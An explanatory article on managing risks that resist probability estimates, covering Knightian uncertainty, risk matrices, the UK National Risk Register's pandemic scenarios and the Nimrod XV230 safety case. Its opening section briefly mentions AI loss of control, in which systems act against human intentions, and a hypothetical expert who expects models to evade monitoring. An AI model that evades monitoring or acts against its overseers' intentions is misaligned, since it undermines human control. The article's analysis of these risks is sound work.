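# Risk management methods for harms that resist probability estimates

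## When a harm cannot be given a probability

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong with a system or activity, judging how serious each danger is, and reducing it until someone with the authority to do so accepts what remains. Safety standards express risk as some combination of a harm's severity and its likelihood, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which reviews how those standards apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. An engineer can often estimate severity without waiting for a disaster, for example by using a map and a price list to work out roughly what a deeper flood would destroy. Likelihood is harder to estimate because it normally comes from counting past events, and some harms have not happened yet.

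### How a long record yields a probability

The probability of a house fire can be estimated by counting past fires. Fire services in England attended 26,180 dwelling fires in the year to March 2026, according to *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (UK Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2026). England had 25.8 million homes in March 2025, according to *Dwelling stock estimates, England*, so there was about one fire per thousand homes that year. The number of fires changes slowly. It was 25,465 a year earlier, 27,018 five years earlier and 31,385 ten years earlier, so one year's rate is a reasonable estimate of the next year's.

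The same records also show how severe the fires were. Of the dwelling fires, 29% caused no fire damage and 14% spread beyond the room where they began. The fires killed 184 people, or about seven per thousand fires. Multiplying this by the yearly rate of fires per home gives roughly seven deaths per million homes a year, which is a risk in the full sense because it combines probability and severity.

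Insurers generalise this by modelling the total loss over a period as X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N, where N is the number of events and each Z is the loss from one of them. If events arrive independently at a steady rate of r per year, and the size of a loss does not depend on when it occurs, the expected loss over t years is r × t × (average Z). A company that insures 100,000 typical homes should expect about 100 fires a year, and in most years between 80 and 120. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for situations like this, where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. A firm in that position can average over many ventures, so its losses become, as Knight put it, a fixed cost like any other.

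Even fire statistics provide the least evidence about the most severe harms. In the year to March 2026, purpose-built high-rise flats had the lowest death rate of any type of dwelling, at 2.9 deaths per thousand fires. In the year to March 2018, fires in these flats killed 73 people, 72 of them in the Grenfell Tower fire. An analyst who had only the latest year's figures would see no sign that a fire on that scale was possible.

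### Unknown odds, disputed causes, incomplete lists

Knight used "uncertainty" for the opposite situation, in which a case is too nearly unique to group with others. His example in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works. The manufacturer can name the possible outcomes, but there are too few comparable decisions to tabulate. A novice's use of an AI model to make a biological weapon presents the same problem. People can describe the outcome and something of its severity, but there is no series of attempts from which to calculate the rate r. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. "Could not rule out" describes the limits of the tests, and rewording it cannot produce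 a probability.

Sometimes a harm cannot be given a probability because experts disagree about how it would come about. The clearest AI example is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot regain control or can do so only at extreme cost. Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for it: the systems must have the necessary capabilities, they must tend to use them against human intentions, and people must deploy them with enough access to do damage. Experts disagree about which capabilities would be enough. Some think loss of control is implausible because they expect that AI systems will never acquire those capabilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time. Suppose one expert trusts monitoring and estimates a 1% probability, while another expects models to evade it and estimates 31%. The average is 16%, which matches neither expert's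 view of what would happen.

The list of outcomes may also be incomplete. Probabilities must add up to one, and nobody can sensibly divide that total among outcomes when some of them have not been thought of. An analyst can add an entry for "something else" but cannot say how bad it would be. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, contrast frontier AI with medicine. Doctors who worry that a new drug harms the liver already know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often the drug causes it. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has no such list of harms, because users find new applications for the model after release and connect it to other software, which may cause harms that no tester had a category for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore sort catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those unimagined,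 and propose writing detailed stories to shrink the last group before anyone estimates probabilities.

Deep uncertainty is the common name for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the list of possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, describe a level at which people can name several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. Real cases usually combine these problems, which are worth separating because they need different remedies. More data helps with unknown probabilities. Disputes about causes call for experiments whose results would differ under the rival accounts. The list of outcomes grows only when someone imagines a new one or an unexpected one occurs.

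### The Bayesian objection

Many economists and statisticians hold that every harm can be given a probability. Mises Wire, which sides with Knight, counts Milton Friedman among the mainstream economists who rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, which a person's betting behaviour reveals. Someone who thinks 20p is exactly the fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if an event occurs has a probability of 0.2 for that event, whether or not anything like it has happened before. A reader commenting on *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that even a person who can do no better than give each of n outcomes a probability of 1/n has a legitimate distribution and can calculate expected values with it.

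Knight conceded much of this. He accepted that someone who has to bet on a draw from an urn, knowing only that it contains red and black balls, must act as if the chances were equal. He also thought that in a single isolated decision, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. But he replied that people both make an estimate and judge how far to trust it, and that their actions depend as much on the second judgement as on the first.

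Two people can start with the same probability and need to revise it by different amounts after seeing the same evidence. Suppose each gives a probability of 1/2 to drawing a red ball from an urn. One has counted the balls and found that half are red. The other knows nothing about the mixture and treats every proportion of red as equally likely. Three balls are then drawn, each returned before the next draw, and all three are red. The person who counted stays at 1/2. The other should move to 4/5, by Laplace's rule that after s successes in n trials the next success has probability (s + 1)/(n + 2).

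An estimator also has wide freedom to choose a probability when there is little evidence to constrain it. Assigning equal probabilities to "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives catastrophe a probability of 1/2. Dividing catastrophe into attack, accident and loss of control, and assigning equal probabilities to the resulting four outcomes, gives it 3/4. Comparison with past events leaves similar freedom because, as Knight observed, anyone can form a class of like cases by defining likeness loosely enough. Small choices like these can settle a decision. Suppose a rule forbids any product with an expected toll above ten deaths a year, and a product could cause a harm that would kill 100,000 people. The product passes if the annual probability of that harm is 1 in 20,000 and fails if it is 1 in 5,000, and without past events nobody can show which figure is right.

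A careful Bayesian would not split outcomes so crudely, and can represent a shaky estimate by spreading belief over many possible probabilities. That is a fair answer for an individual thinking honestly, but it is much less help to a regulator who gets the number from a company that wants to sell the product. The Bayesian is right that refusing to state a probability does not keep one out of the decision, since whoever releases a product has acted as if the danger were small enough. Asking experts for probabilities therefore remains a serious alternative to the other methods.

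### The methods on offer

Most of the alternatives start from a threat model, a specific account of how a harm could unfold, from cause to damage. They differ in how they handle the missing probability.

A risk matrix is a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and categories of severity along the other. A hazard's priority depends on which square it falls in. The matrix still requires a judgement of likelihood, but only a rough one. Planners often pair it with a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of the hazard that they use as the basis for planning.

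In scenario planning, people describe several possible futures in detail and test their plans against each, without predicting which will occur. They look for a plan that performs acceptably in all of them, which RAND calls a robust plan, rather than one that is ideal for the future they consider most likely.

A trigger-based plan postpones part of the decision until more evidence is available. Planners choose something they can measure and set a trigger point, a value short of the danger level, at which a planned action must begin.

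A precautionary threshold is a level of danger or ignorance at which protection is required before anyone has shown harm. It moves the burden of proof onto whoever wants the protection lifted.

In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries to find ways a system can fail. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low.

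The alternative is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgements from experts and combining them. In the Delphi method, a long-established version, a panel answers a series of questionnaires aimed at reaching a consensus.

AI developers combine these pieces into two larger instruments. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It must support a decision to deploy the system, deploy it with restrictions or withhold it, and a reader must be able to reject it. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases transfer easily to AI, because engineers devised them for mature technical systems and they lose value when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out dangers that its writers never considered, so it may make its readers overconfident.

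A scaling policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published set of rules linking what its AI models can do to the safeguards it will apply. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. The rules are mostly if-then commitments based on capability thresholds. Once a model reaches a stated level of ability, or the developer can no longer rule out that it has, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The policy has to support decisions about when to test a model, how tightly to guard it against theft, whether to release it and whether to stop developing it. Developers cannot test how likely an attack is, but they can test what a model could do for an attacker, so they can use capability thresholds without estimating a probability. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies respond to a crossed threshold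 by withholding release or halting development, while others add further safeguards. Many leave out the safety margin that regulatory guidance calls for to cover errors in testing.

### Five tests

Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these practices work for AI in the real world. Other fields have used them for longer, and their records of success and failure can be compared using five tests.

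A *miss* is a real danger that a method rated acceptable. For rare harms, the absence of accidents is very weak evidence that a method has no misses. Ten years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 26%. Better evidence comes from past disasters, where investigators can check what the assessors wrote beforehand, and from trials in which someone plants a known fault and sees who finds it.

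A false alarm is a restriction on something that proves harmless. An assessor who forbids everything will never miss a danger, so a low count of missed dangers is not evidence of good judgment unless false alarms are counted too. False alarms are harder to detect than missed dangers because a ban can prevent the experience that would show it was unnecessary. The most informative cases are those in which someone later relaxed the restriction and observed the results.

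Two competent teams with the same evidence should reach similar ratings. If they don't, the rating depends on who did the assessment. Red-teaming may have this problem, since Bengio and colleagues report that a team's make-up and instructions can change what it finds. However, agreement doesn't prove that a rating is accurate, because assessors with the same training may miss the same things.

A risk management method is worth using only if it changes decisions, for example by leading someone to build a higher wall, delay a launch or withdraw a product. An assessment finished after the decision does not meet this standard, however thorough and well reasoned it is.

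Methods differ in how easily an assessor can steer them toward a preferred answer. This matters because assessors often have money, a schedule or a reputation at stake in the result. Ziosi and colleagues describe "external" audits of AI systems in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. An assessor has little room to adjust a water level on a public gauge, but a great deal of room when choosing an adjective such as "unlikely" or a probability for an event that has never occurred.

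## The UK National Risk Register and the likelihood-impact matrix

Since 2008 the UK government has published a National Risk Register, a list of the emergencies that could seriously damage the country. It is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, which officials and local emergency planners use to decide what to prepare for. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared in July 2026. The register places nuclear accidents, cyber attacks, floods and pandemics on one risk matrix, although some of these have long records and others have almost none. A public inquiry has compared the older entries on infectious disease with the COVID-19 pandemic, providing an unusually full account of how the method performed.

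### Placing a hazard on the grid

A government department takes charge of each risk and starts by choosing a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) defines this as the worst plausible form of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely variations. A 2019 method paper, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, explains that without this rule, officials might compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others.

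The department then estimates the chance that this scenario will occur at least once in the next five years. For terrorism and other deliberate acts, the period is two years because such threats change faster. Analysts assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and also express the result as a percentage.

Impact takes more work. The department scores the scenario from 0 to 5 under seven headings: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. It then combines the seven into one overall score. These are the 2025 scales for likelihood, with deaths and cost as examples of impact:

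| Score | Chance of the scenario | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The likelihood scale is logarithmic, with each boundary five times the one before. One grid can therefore cover both a one-in-a-thousand event and a one-in-three event, and a department does not have to choose between 7% and 20%, because both fall in the same band. The UK government describes the impact scale as logarithmic too, and the bands for deaths do rise about fivefold per step. But the overall impact score, which combines deaths, financial losses, public outrage and damage to foreign relations, is only ordinal. It ranks scenarios without specifying how much worse a 4 is than a 3.

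Finally, officials plot the two scores, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic a 5–25% chance and a catastrophic impact, so it sits in the top row, in the second column from the right.

Much depends on the first step, because most hazards can vary in severity. Suppose that over five years a river has a 10% chance of a flood that kills about 30 people and a 0.5% chance of one that kills about 500. If deaths are the only harm, a department scores the hazard 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact if it plans for the smaller flood, but 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact if it plans for the larger one. Both scores are correct, and which one appears on the matrix depends on which flood is judged to be the "reasonable" worst case. Anyone who wants a hazard to look less severe can therefore argue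 that the worse version is far-fetched.

Officials also excluded from the 2014 and 2016 assessments any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in five years, according to *Module 1 report*, the first report of the Covid-19 inquiry (Hallett, 2024). A hazard with no defensible probability has to meet this threshold before anyone considers how bad it would be.

Severity can be hard to judge too. In the January 2025 register, the loss of drinking water was in the bottom row, with a "minor" impact. Eighteen months later it was in the top row, in the same cell as a pandemic. The UK government attributes the change to further analysis, which found much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. Anyone relying on the 2025 edition would have ranked water near the bottom.

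### Where the grid misorders hazards

The standard mathematical criticism of risk matrices is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox, a risk analyst, measured the size of a risk by its expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by its severity, and examined how well a matrix ranks hazards by size.

One defect is poor resolution, meaning that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A related defect is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. In the register's cell for a 1–5% chance and 201–1,000 deaths, the expected number of deaths could be anything from 2 to 50. The top row, "over 1,000" deaths, has no upper limit, so it covers both a large industrial accident and the death of half the population.

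A matrix can also reverse the order of two risks. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably fall in the top frequency category, so the rating depends on the size of each spill, and the ten-pound leak gets the higher rating. Yet the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much.

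A simple grid can give the higher rating to the hazard with the lower expected harm. Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the grid splits each axis at 0.5. A hazard that is low on both is rated "low", one that is high on only one is rated "medium", and one that is high on both is rated "high". Suppose also that likelier hazards are milder, with probability and severity always adding up to 0.75. A hazard at (0.375, 0.375) has an expected harm of 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.141 and is rated "low". A hazard at (0.10, 0.65) has an expected harm of 0.065, less than half as much, but is rated "medium".

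This pair is typical. If the probability is p, the severity is 0.75 − p and the expected harm is p(0.75 − p). The matrix rates hazards "low" when p is between 0.25 and 0.5, where the expected harm is never below 0.125. It rates them "medium" everywhere else on the line, where the expected harm is never above 0.125. So whenever two of these hazards get different ratings, the one with the smaller expected harm gets the higher rating. If the hazards are spread evenly along the line, someone who follows the matrix and tosses a coin to break ties will pick the larger risk only 28% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin every time. This is why Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless".

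The assumption behind the example is plausible for a national register, which mixes frequent small harms with rare large ones. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* points out that many collections of hazards have this mix.

Eight to Late sets out Cox's three rules for colouring a risk matrix consistently. Every hazard in a red cell must be a larger risk than every hazard in a green one. A small increase in probability and severity must not turn green into red without passing through a colour in between. Equal risks should get equal colours, at least at the two extremes. A three-by-three grid with three colours can obey these rules in only one way, with red in the cell where both scores are highest, green all along the lowest-probability and lowest-severity edges, and yellow in the rest. A hazard in the lowest probability band is then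 green however severe it is, because that band runs down to zero and some of the hazards in it are negligible. Even a logically consistent matrix may therefore be dangerous to use for a possible catastrophe whose probability nobody knows.

The register's logarithmic scales avoid part of the problem. Hazards with equal expected harm lie along straight diagonals on these scales, so a reader who ranks hazards by diagonal will misorder only those with similar expected harm, if every band has an upper and a lower limit. But the top impact band has no upper limit. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 800,000 deaths has an expected toll of 800 and scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A one-in-five chance of 900 deaths has an expected toll of only 180, but it looks worse on the matrix because it scores 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact. The register's scales are therefore least reliable for comparing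 the largest disasters.

Krisper concludes that organisations should replace matrices with estimated ranges of probability and loss, which a computer can then combine by simulation. This is good advice where records exist, but without them somebody still has to supply the ranges, and the simulation adds no evidence that they are right.

Defenders of the matrix usually describe it as a tool for discussion and triage. Risk managers often use one to think through what might happen and what they could do about it. For that purpose it only has to separate the hazards that need attention from those that plainly do not, and prompt debate about the doubtful ones. The government uses the scenarios to identify consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power, and builds general capabilities to deal with them, rather than simply spending money in order of rank.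 Cox himself recommended using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements embedded in them, and noted that little research had checked whether they improve decisions.

This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because a rating remains in the matrix after the discussion that produced it, and people who were not there see the rating without the doubts. A mistaken rating can also end the investigation of a hazard, as happened when assessors wrongly rated one in the Nimrod, a military aircraft, as improbable.

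### How people read the grid

Even a sound matrix helps only if people read it correctly. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments on this by researchers at the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication. The samples matched the UK population by age and sex. The researchers modelled their matrices on the one in the National Risk Register and used its likelihood bands, but the hazards were imaginary floods called A and B.

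In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw one of four layouts. Most could read a single risk from any of them, averaging between 6.5 and 6.8 correct answers out of 8. Comparing risks was much harder. On 18 questions such as which of two risks had fallen more in likelihood, people averaged 7.60 correct answers with a standard grid, 7.20 with square cells, 7.75 with cells that grew larger towards the top right, and 7.21 with a paragraph of text. Only the grid with growing cells led to a statistically significant improvement over the text, of about half a question.

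The researchers suspected that the axis labels were to blame. On an axis numbered 1 to 5, a fall from 5 to 4 looks the same as a fall from 2 to 1, although the first removes far more risk. In the second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, half saw labels of 1 to 5 and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers also varied the layout, and whether the explanation of each level stood in a separate key or on the axes (for the text version, in the paragraph itself). The average scores out of 18 were:

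| Layout | Labels 1–5, separate key | Labels 1–5, built-in key | Labels 1–625, separate key | Labels 1–625, built-in key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard grid | 7.60 | 7.84 | 10.32 | 10.86 |
| Growing cells | 7.40 | 8.36 | 10.10 | 11.05 |
| Text | 7.23 | 7.09 | 10.91 | 9.19 |

Changing the labels raised the overall average from 7.61 to 10.39. Part of the gain came from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, because the answers could almost be read from the new labels. The advantage remained large when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out. The grid itself mattered much less, since text with the new labels and a separate key scored 10.91, almost as high as the best matrix.

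*Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a later summary by Sutherland and Protopopescu, compares 7 correct answers with the old matrix to 11 with a new design that has both growing cells and new axis labels, and reports that the 2020 register adopted the new design's shape. The 2025 register still has the growing cells, but its axes run from 1 to 5. The closest layout in the experiment scored 8.36, against 11.05 for the same layout with the new labels. The government thus adopted the growing cells, which made little difference, but not the labels, which made a large one. It would have good reason not to use the new labels for impact, because they would imply that a catastrophe is exactly 625 times as bad as a minor event, and an ordinal score cannot support that. This objection does not apply to likelihood, where each band is five times the last.

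The participants were members of the public, whereas the register is for professionals. In the first experiment the layout made no detectable difference to people who had used matrices before, but there were too few of them to rule out a difference. Expertise may not help with every error. Sutherland and Protopopescu found that coloured cells biased people towards actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias.

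### The gap between two disease scenarios

Pandemic influenza ranked first among the UK's civil emergency risks from 2005 until just before Covid-19. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. That comes to about 14% over five years. In 2019, many people in the UK and abroad believed that the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic.

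Hallett found that the assessments contained only two scenarios for human infectious disease. For pandemic influenza, officials assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 750,000 people would die, which they raised to 820,000 in 2019. For a new infectious disease other than influenza, they assumed 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths in both 2014 and 2019, and somewhat more in 2016. Covid-19 was a new disease that spread as widely as influenza, and its UK death toll fell between the 2019 figures of 200 and 820,000.

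The health department based the smaller scenario solely on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus disease. In 2013 the government's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens had described the emergence of a new infection as likely, but said it could suggest no further estimate of likelihood or impact. The department's scenario nevertheless gave a figure of 200 deaths, which implied that a new disease would not spread far enough to cause a pandemic.

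The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about what the government could do. The influenza scenario left out the effect of any countermeasures, on the grounds that this would depend on the virus. The scenario for a new disease assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Nobody worked through a large outbreak in which contact tracing would be the first step but might not be enough.

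Officials based their preparations on the scenarios. They planned to cope with deaths from influenza more than to prevent them, and the country had no system that it could quickly expand to test, trace and isolate people. The only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. According to successive risk assessments, a national plan for SARS existed and would serve for similar outbreaks. Hallett asked for this plan, received only individual health agencies' interim plans, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. Officials also had not assessed the harm that the response itself could do. In 2022 a government board described this as a significant gap, since lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020.

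Her report lists five flaws in the assessment of risk. Officials relied too much on one scenario, neglected prevention, and did not consider how one emergency could set off others. They also overlooked long-term vulnerabilities such as poor health and poverty, and failed to connect the assessment to what the country could do.

Several officials and departments argued that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the office that produced the assessments, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything. The system was meant to build capabilities that people could adapt quickly, and her staff lacked the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios. The government reasoned that a plan for influenza would largely work for any disease that spreads through the air. Experts across the Western world had also advised that influenza was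 the greatest danger, and Hallett accepts that it still is.

The defence is weak on this point, although it deserves a hearing because an inquiry knows which scenario turned out to matter. The assessments already distinguished influenza from other diseases and pandemics from small outbreaks, but they did not include a pandemic of something other than influenza. Including it would have required one more scenario, and SARS and MERS had already shown that new coronaviruses could infect and kill people.

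Some of the criticism was also made in advance rather than in hindsight. In a 2010 review of the response to swine flu, Dame Deirdre Hine recorded concern that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. The chief scientific adviser, Sir Mark Walport, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the assessment unevenly when making decisions about prevention, and he raised the matter twice more in 2014. His successor, Sir Patrick Vallance, warned in July 2019 that the method did not capture links between risks well enough.

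Officials had ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks for fifteen years, so the pandemic entry was a success judged by its position on the grid. The mistake was in the other entry, which treated a new disease as a contained outbreak. A better formula for combining likelihood and impact would not have helped, because the scenario that mattered was not on the grid. This problem is more basic than any Cox identified, since his criticisms concern how a matrix ranks hazards that somebody has already described.

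### Changes since Covid-19

In 2021 the government commissioned the first external review of its method, from the Royal Academy of Engineering. The Academy recommended using several scenarios for each risk. It also advised officials to set priorities mainly by impact and by how well prepared the country is, rather than by likelihood, which is often difficult to assess with confidence. Hallett agreed with both points and recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios.

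Giving likelihood less weight is sensible where the figure is little more than a guess, but a government cannot ignore likelihood entirely, because it has to leave out most of the disasters people can imagine. Deciding that a scenario is "plausible" is a judgement of likelihood, and without a number that judgement is harder for others to challenge.

The government has acted on part of this advice. Since 2023 the pandemic scenario has not been limited to influenza, and the 2026 edition plans for "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen. Departments now add a second scenario if its impact or the planning for it would differ substantially from the first. They also rate their confidence in each score, and the page for each risk shows the uncertainty as lines extending from the dot. Experts from industry, charities and universities review the assessments,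 and departments can revise them whenever new evidence arrives. However, the main matrix still shows a pandemic as a single dot, and the scenario still has half the population falling ill, as in 2014, though the government adds that the true proportion could be higher or lower.

The likelihood of a pandemic is hard to estimate even to within one of these broad bands. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) applies a similar method to health hazards over the same five years. It puts the chance of a pandemic from influenza or a new coronavirus above 25%, according to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, whereas the 2026 register gives 5–25%. The two scenarios may differ in detail, but the historical record is not enough to choose between the figures anyway. Three pandemics in a century are compatible, at 95%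 confidence, with a five-year chance of anything from about 3% to about 35%, a range that touches three of the register's five bands, and many of the register's other hazards have poorer historical records.

The government no longer uses the matrix for climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of AI. It classes these as "chronic" risks, which build up over time instead of arriving as a single emergency, and regards the usual estimates of probability and impact as less effective for them. Analysts study them with methods closer to the scenarios that Shell used to explore several futures, and departments must show how they could worsen the emergencies on the matrix. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that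 the 2025 edition already referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk. The guide to the 2026 edition keeps AI in that category, although a sudden loss of control would be the kind of emergency that the government designed the matrix for.

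## The Nimrod aircraft and its safety case

A safety case must include the reasons behind its risk ratings, which a risk matrix leaves out, so that someone else can look for the weak ones. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case listed the hazard that killed them, with a number and a rating. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

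### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a claim, usually that a system is acceptably safe. Its writers break this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result or an inspection. They then give an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims. They also state the context, which is the system's condition and the job it does, and any assumptions they accept without proof. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the guide for British military aircraft, an argument is unfounded without evidence, which itself needs an argument to explain it.

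Here is a small invented example, for a compartment beside an aircraft's fuel tank with a hot pipe running through it:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The risk of a fatal fire in this compartment is acceptably low |
| Context | The aircraft at its present age, flying patrols and refuelling in the air |
| Claim 1, with evidence | Fuel leaks in once per million flying hours (repair records) |
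| Claim 2, with evidence | The pipe is hot for 1% of flying time (operating manual) |
| Claim 3, with evidence | The extinguisher puts out nine fires in ten (tests) |
| Argument | A fatal fire needs a leak, a hot pipe and a failed extinguisher together |
| Assumption | These three things happen independently |

Multiplying the three figures gives one fatal fire per billion flying hours. A critic can challenge any of the figures. If the leak rate is right but the pipe is hot throughout every flight and the compartment has no extinguisher, the estimate rises to one fire per million hours.

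Readers of a safety case should presume the system unsafe until the case shows otherwise, which is the reverse of the burden of proof in a criminal trial. Many engineers draw the argument as a tree of boxes, using a scheme called Goal Structuring Notation.

The practice began in the British nuclear industry. It spread after a fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Until then, regulators had relied largely on detailed rules, which they tended to write after accidents. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that rules alone were not enough. Wilkinson, who worked for the offshore safety regulator in the decade after the disaster, gives the regulators' reasoning in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Rule-writers could not keep up with new technology, and offshore installations differed too much for one rulebook to fit them all.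 Cullen kept some fixed rules, but he also wanted each operator to work out how its own installation could fail and defend its reasoning to a regulator. Parliament's offshore regulations required this from 1992, and the Ministry of Defence extended the requirement to military aircraft in September 2002.

### How the fire started

XV230 entered service in 1969 with a duct that carried hot air between its engines. British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that drew on the duct in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. In his executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave blamed all three design decisions. Most likely, fuel overflowed from a valve during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped into the No. 7 tank dry bay compartment and ignited on the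 duct, which was at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic extinguisher.

On this account, as the Military Aviation Authority points out, no part of the aircraft had failed. The valve and the duct worked as designed, so a search only for parts that might break would have missed the danger. The second most likely source of the fuel was an ordinary leak from a coupling between two pipes.

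### How the safety case was compiled

BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case from 2001. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third and finished in 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case was retrospective, as the aircraft had already been flying for three decades.

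BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was in both. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of the reports. The project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge, also approved the reports without reading them carefully. The wing commander who signed off the safety case had "failed to check carefully", according to the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books).

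Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. BAE Systems had charged several hundred thousand pounds, but nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, had taken part in the work, and few people there knew that the safety case existed. Anyone who wanted to see all of it had to use one particular computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

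The project team then rated the hazards that BAE Systems had left open, and called H73 "tolerable". Several statements in the safety case supported a low rating, and the Military Aviation Authority compares them with the facts:

| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| In-service data make fuel pipe leaks "improbable", at one coupling leak per million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |
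| The duct is in use only when the engines start | The duct routinely carried hot air throughout the flight |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing in others |
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the area | The area had neither |

At one leak per million hours, a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year would average one leak a century. Mechanics at Kinloss could have corrected that figure from memory, and anyone who opened the compartment could have seen that it had no extinguisher. According to Army Technology, George Baber, who led the project team, said after the accident that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher, which would have required further action. Because of the low rating, the team investigated no further. Haddon-Cave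 thought the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

The Nimrod's assessors had listed the right hazard and had records from which they could have estimated part of its probability, unlike the UK's pandemic planners, who had overlooked a scenario that nobody had written down. The safety case failed even though this was a much easier problem than assessing a harm with no history.

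### Writing towards a conclusion

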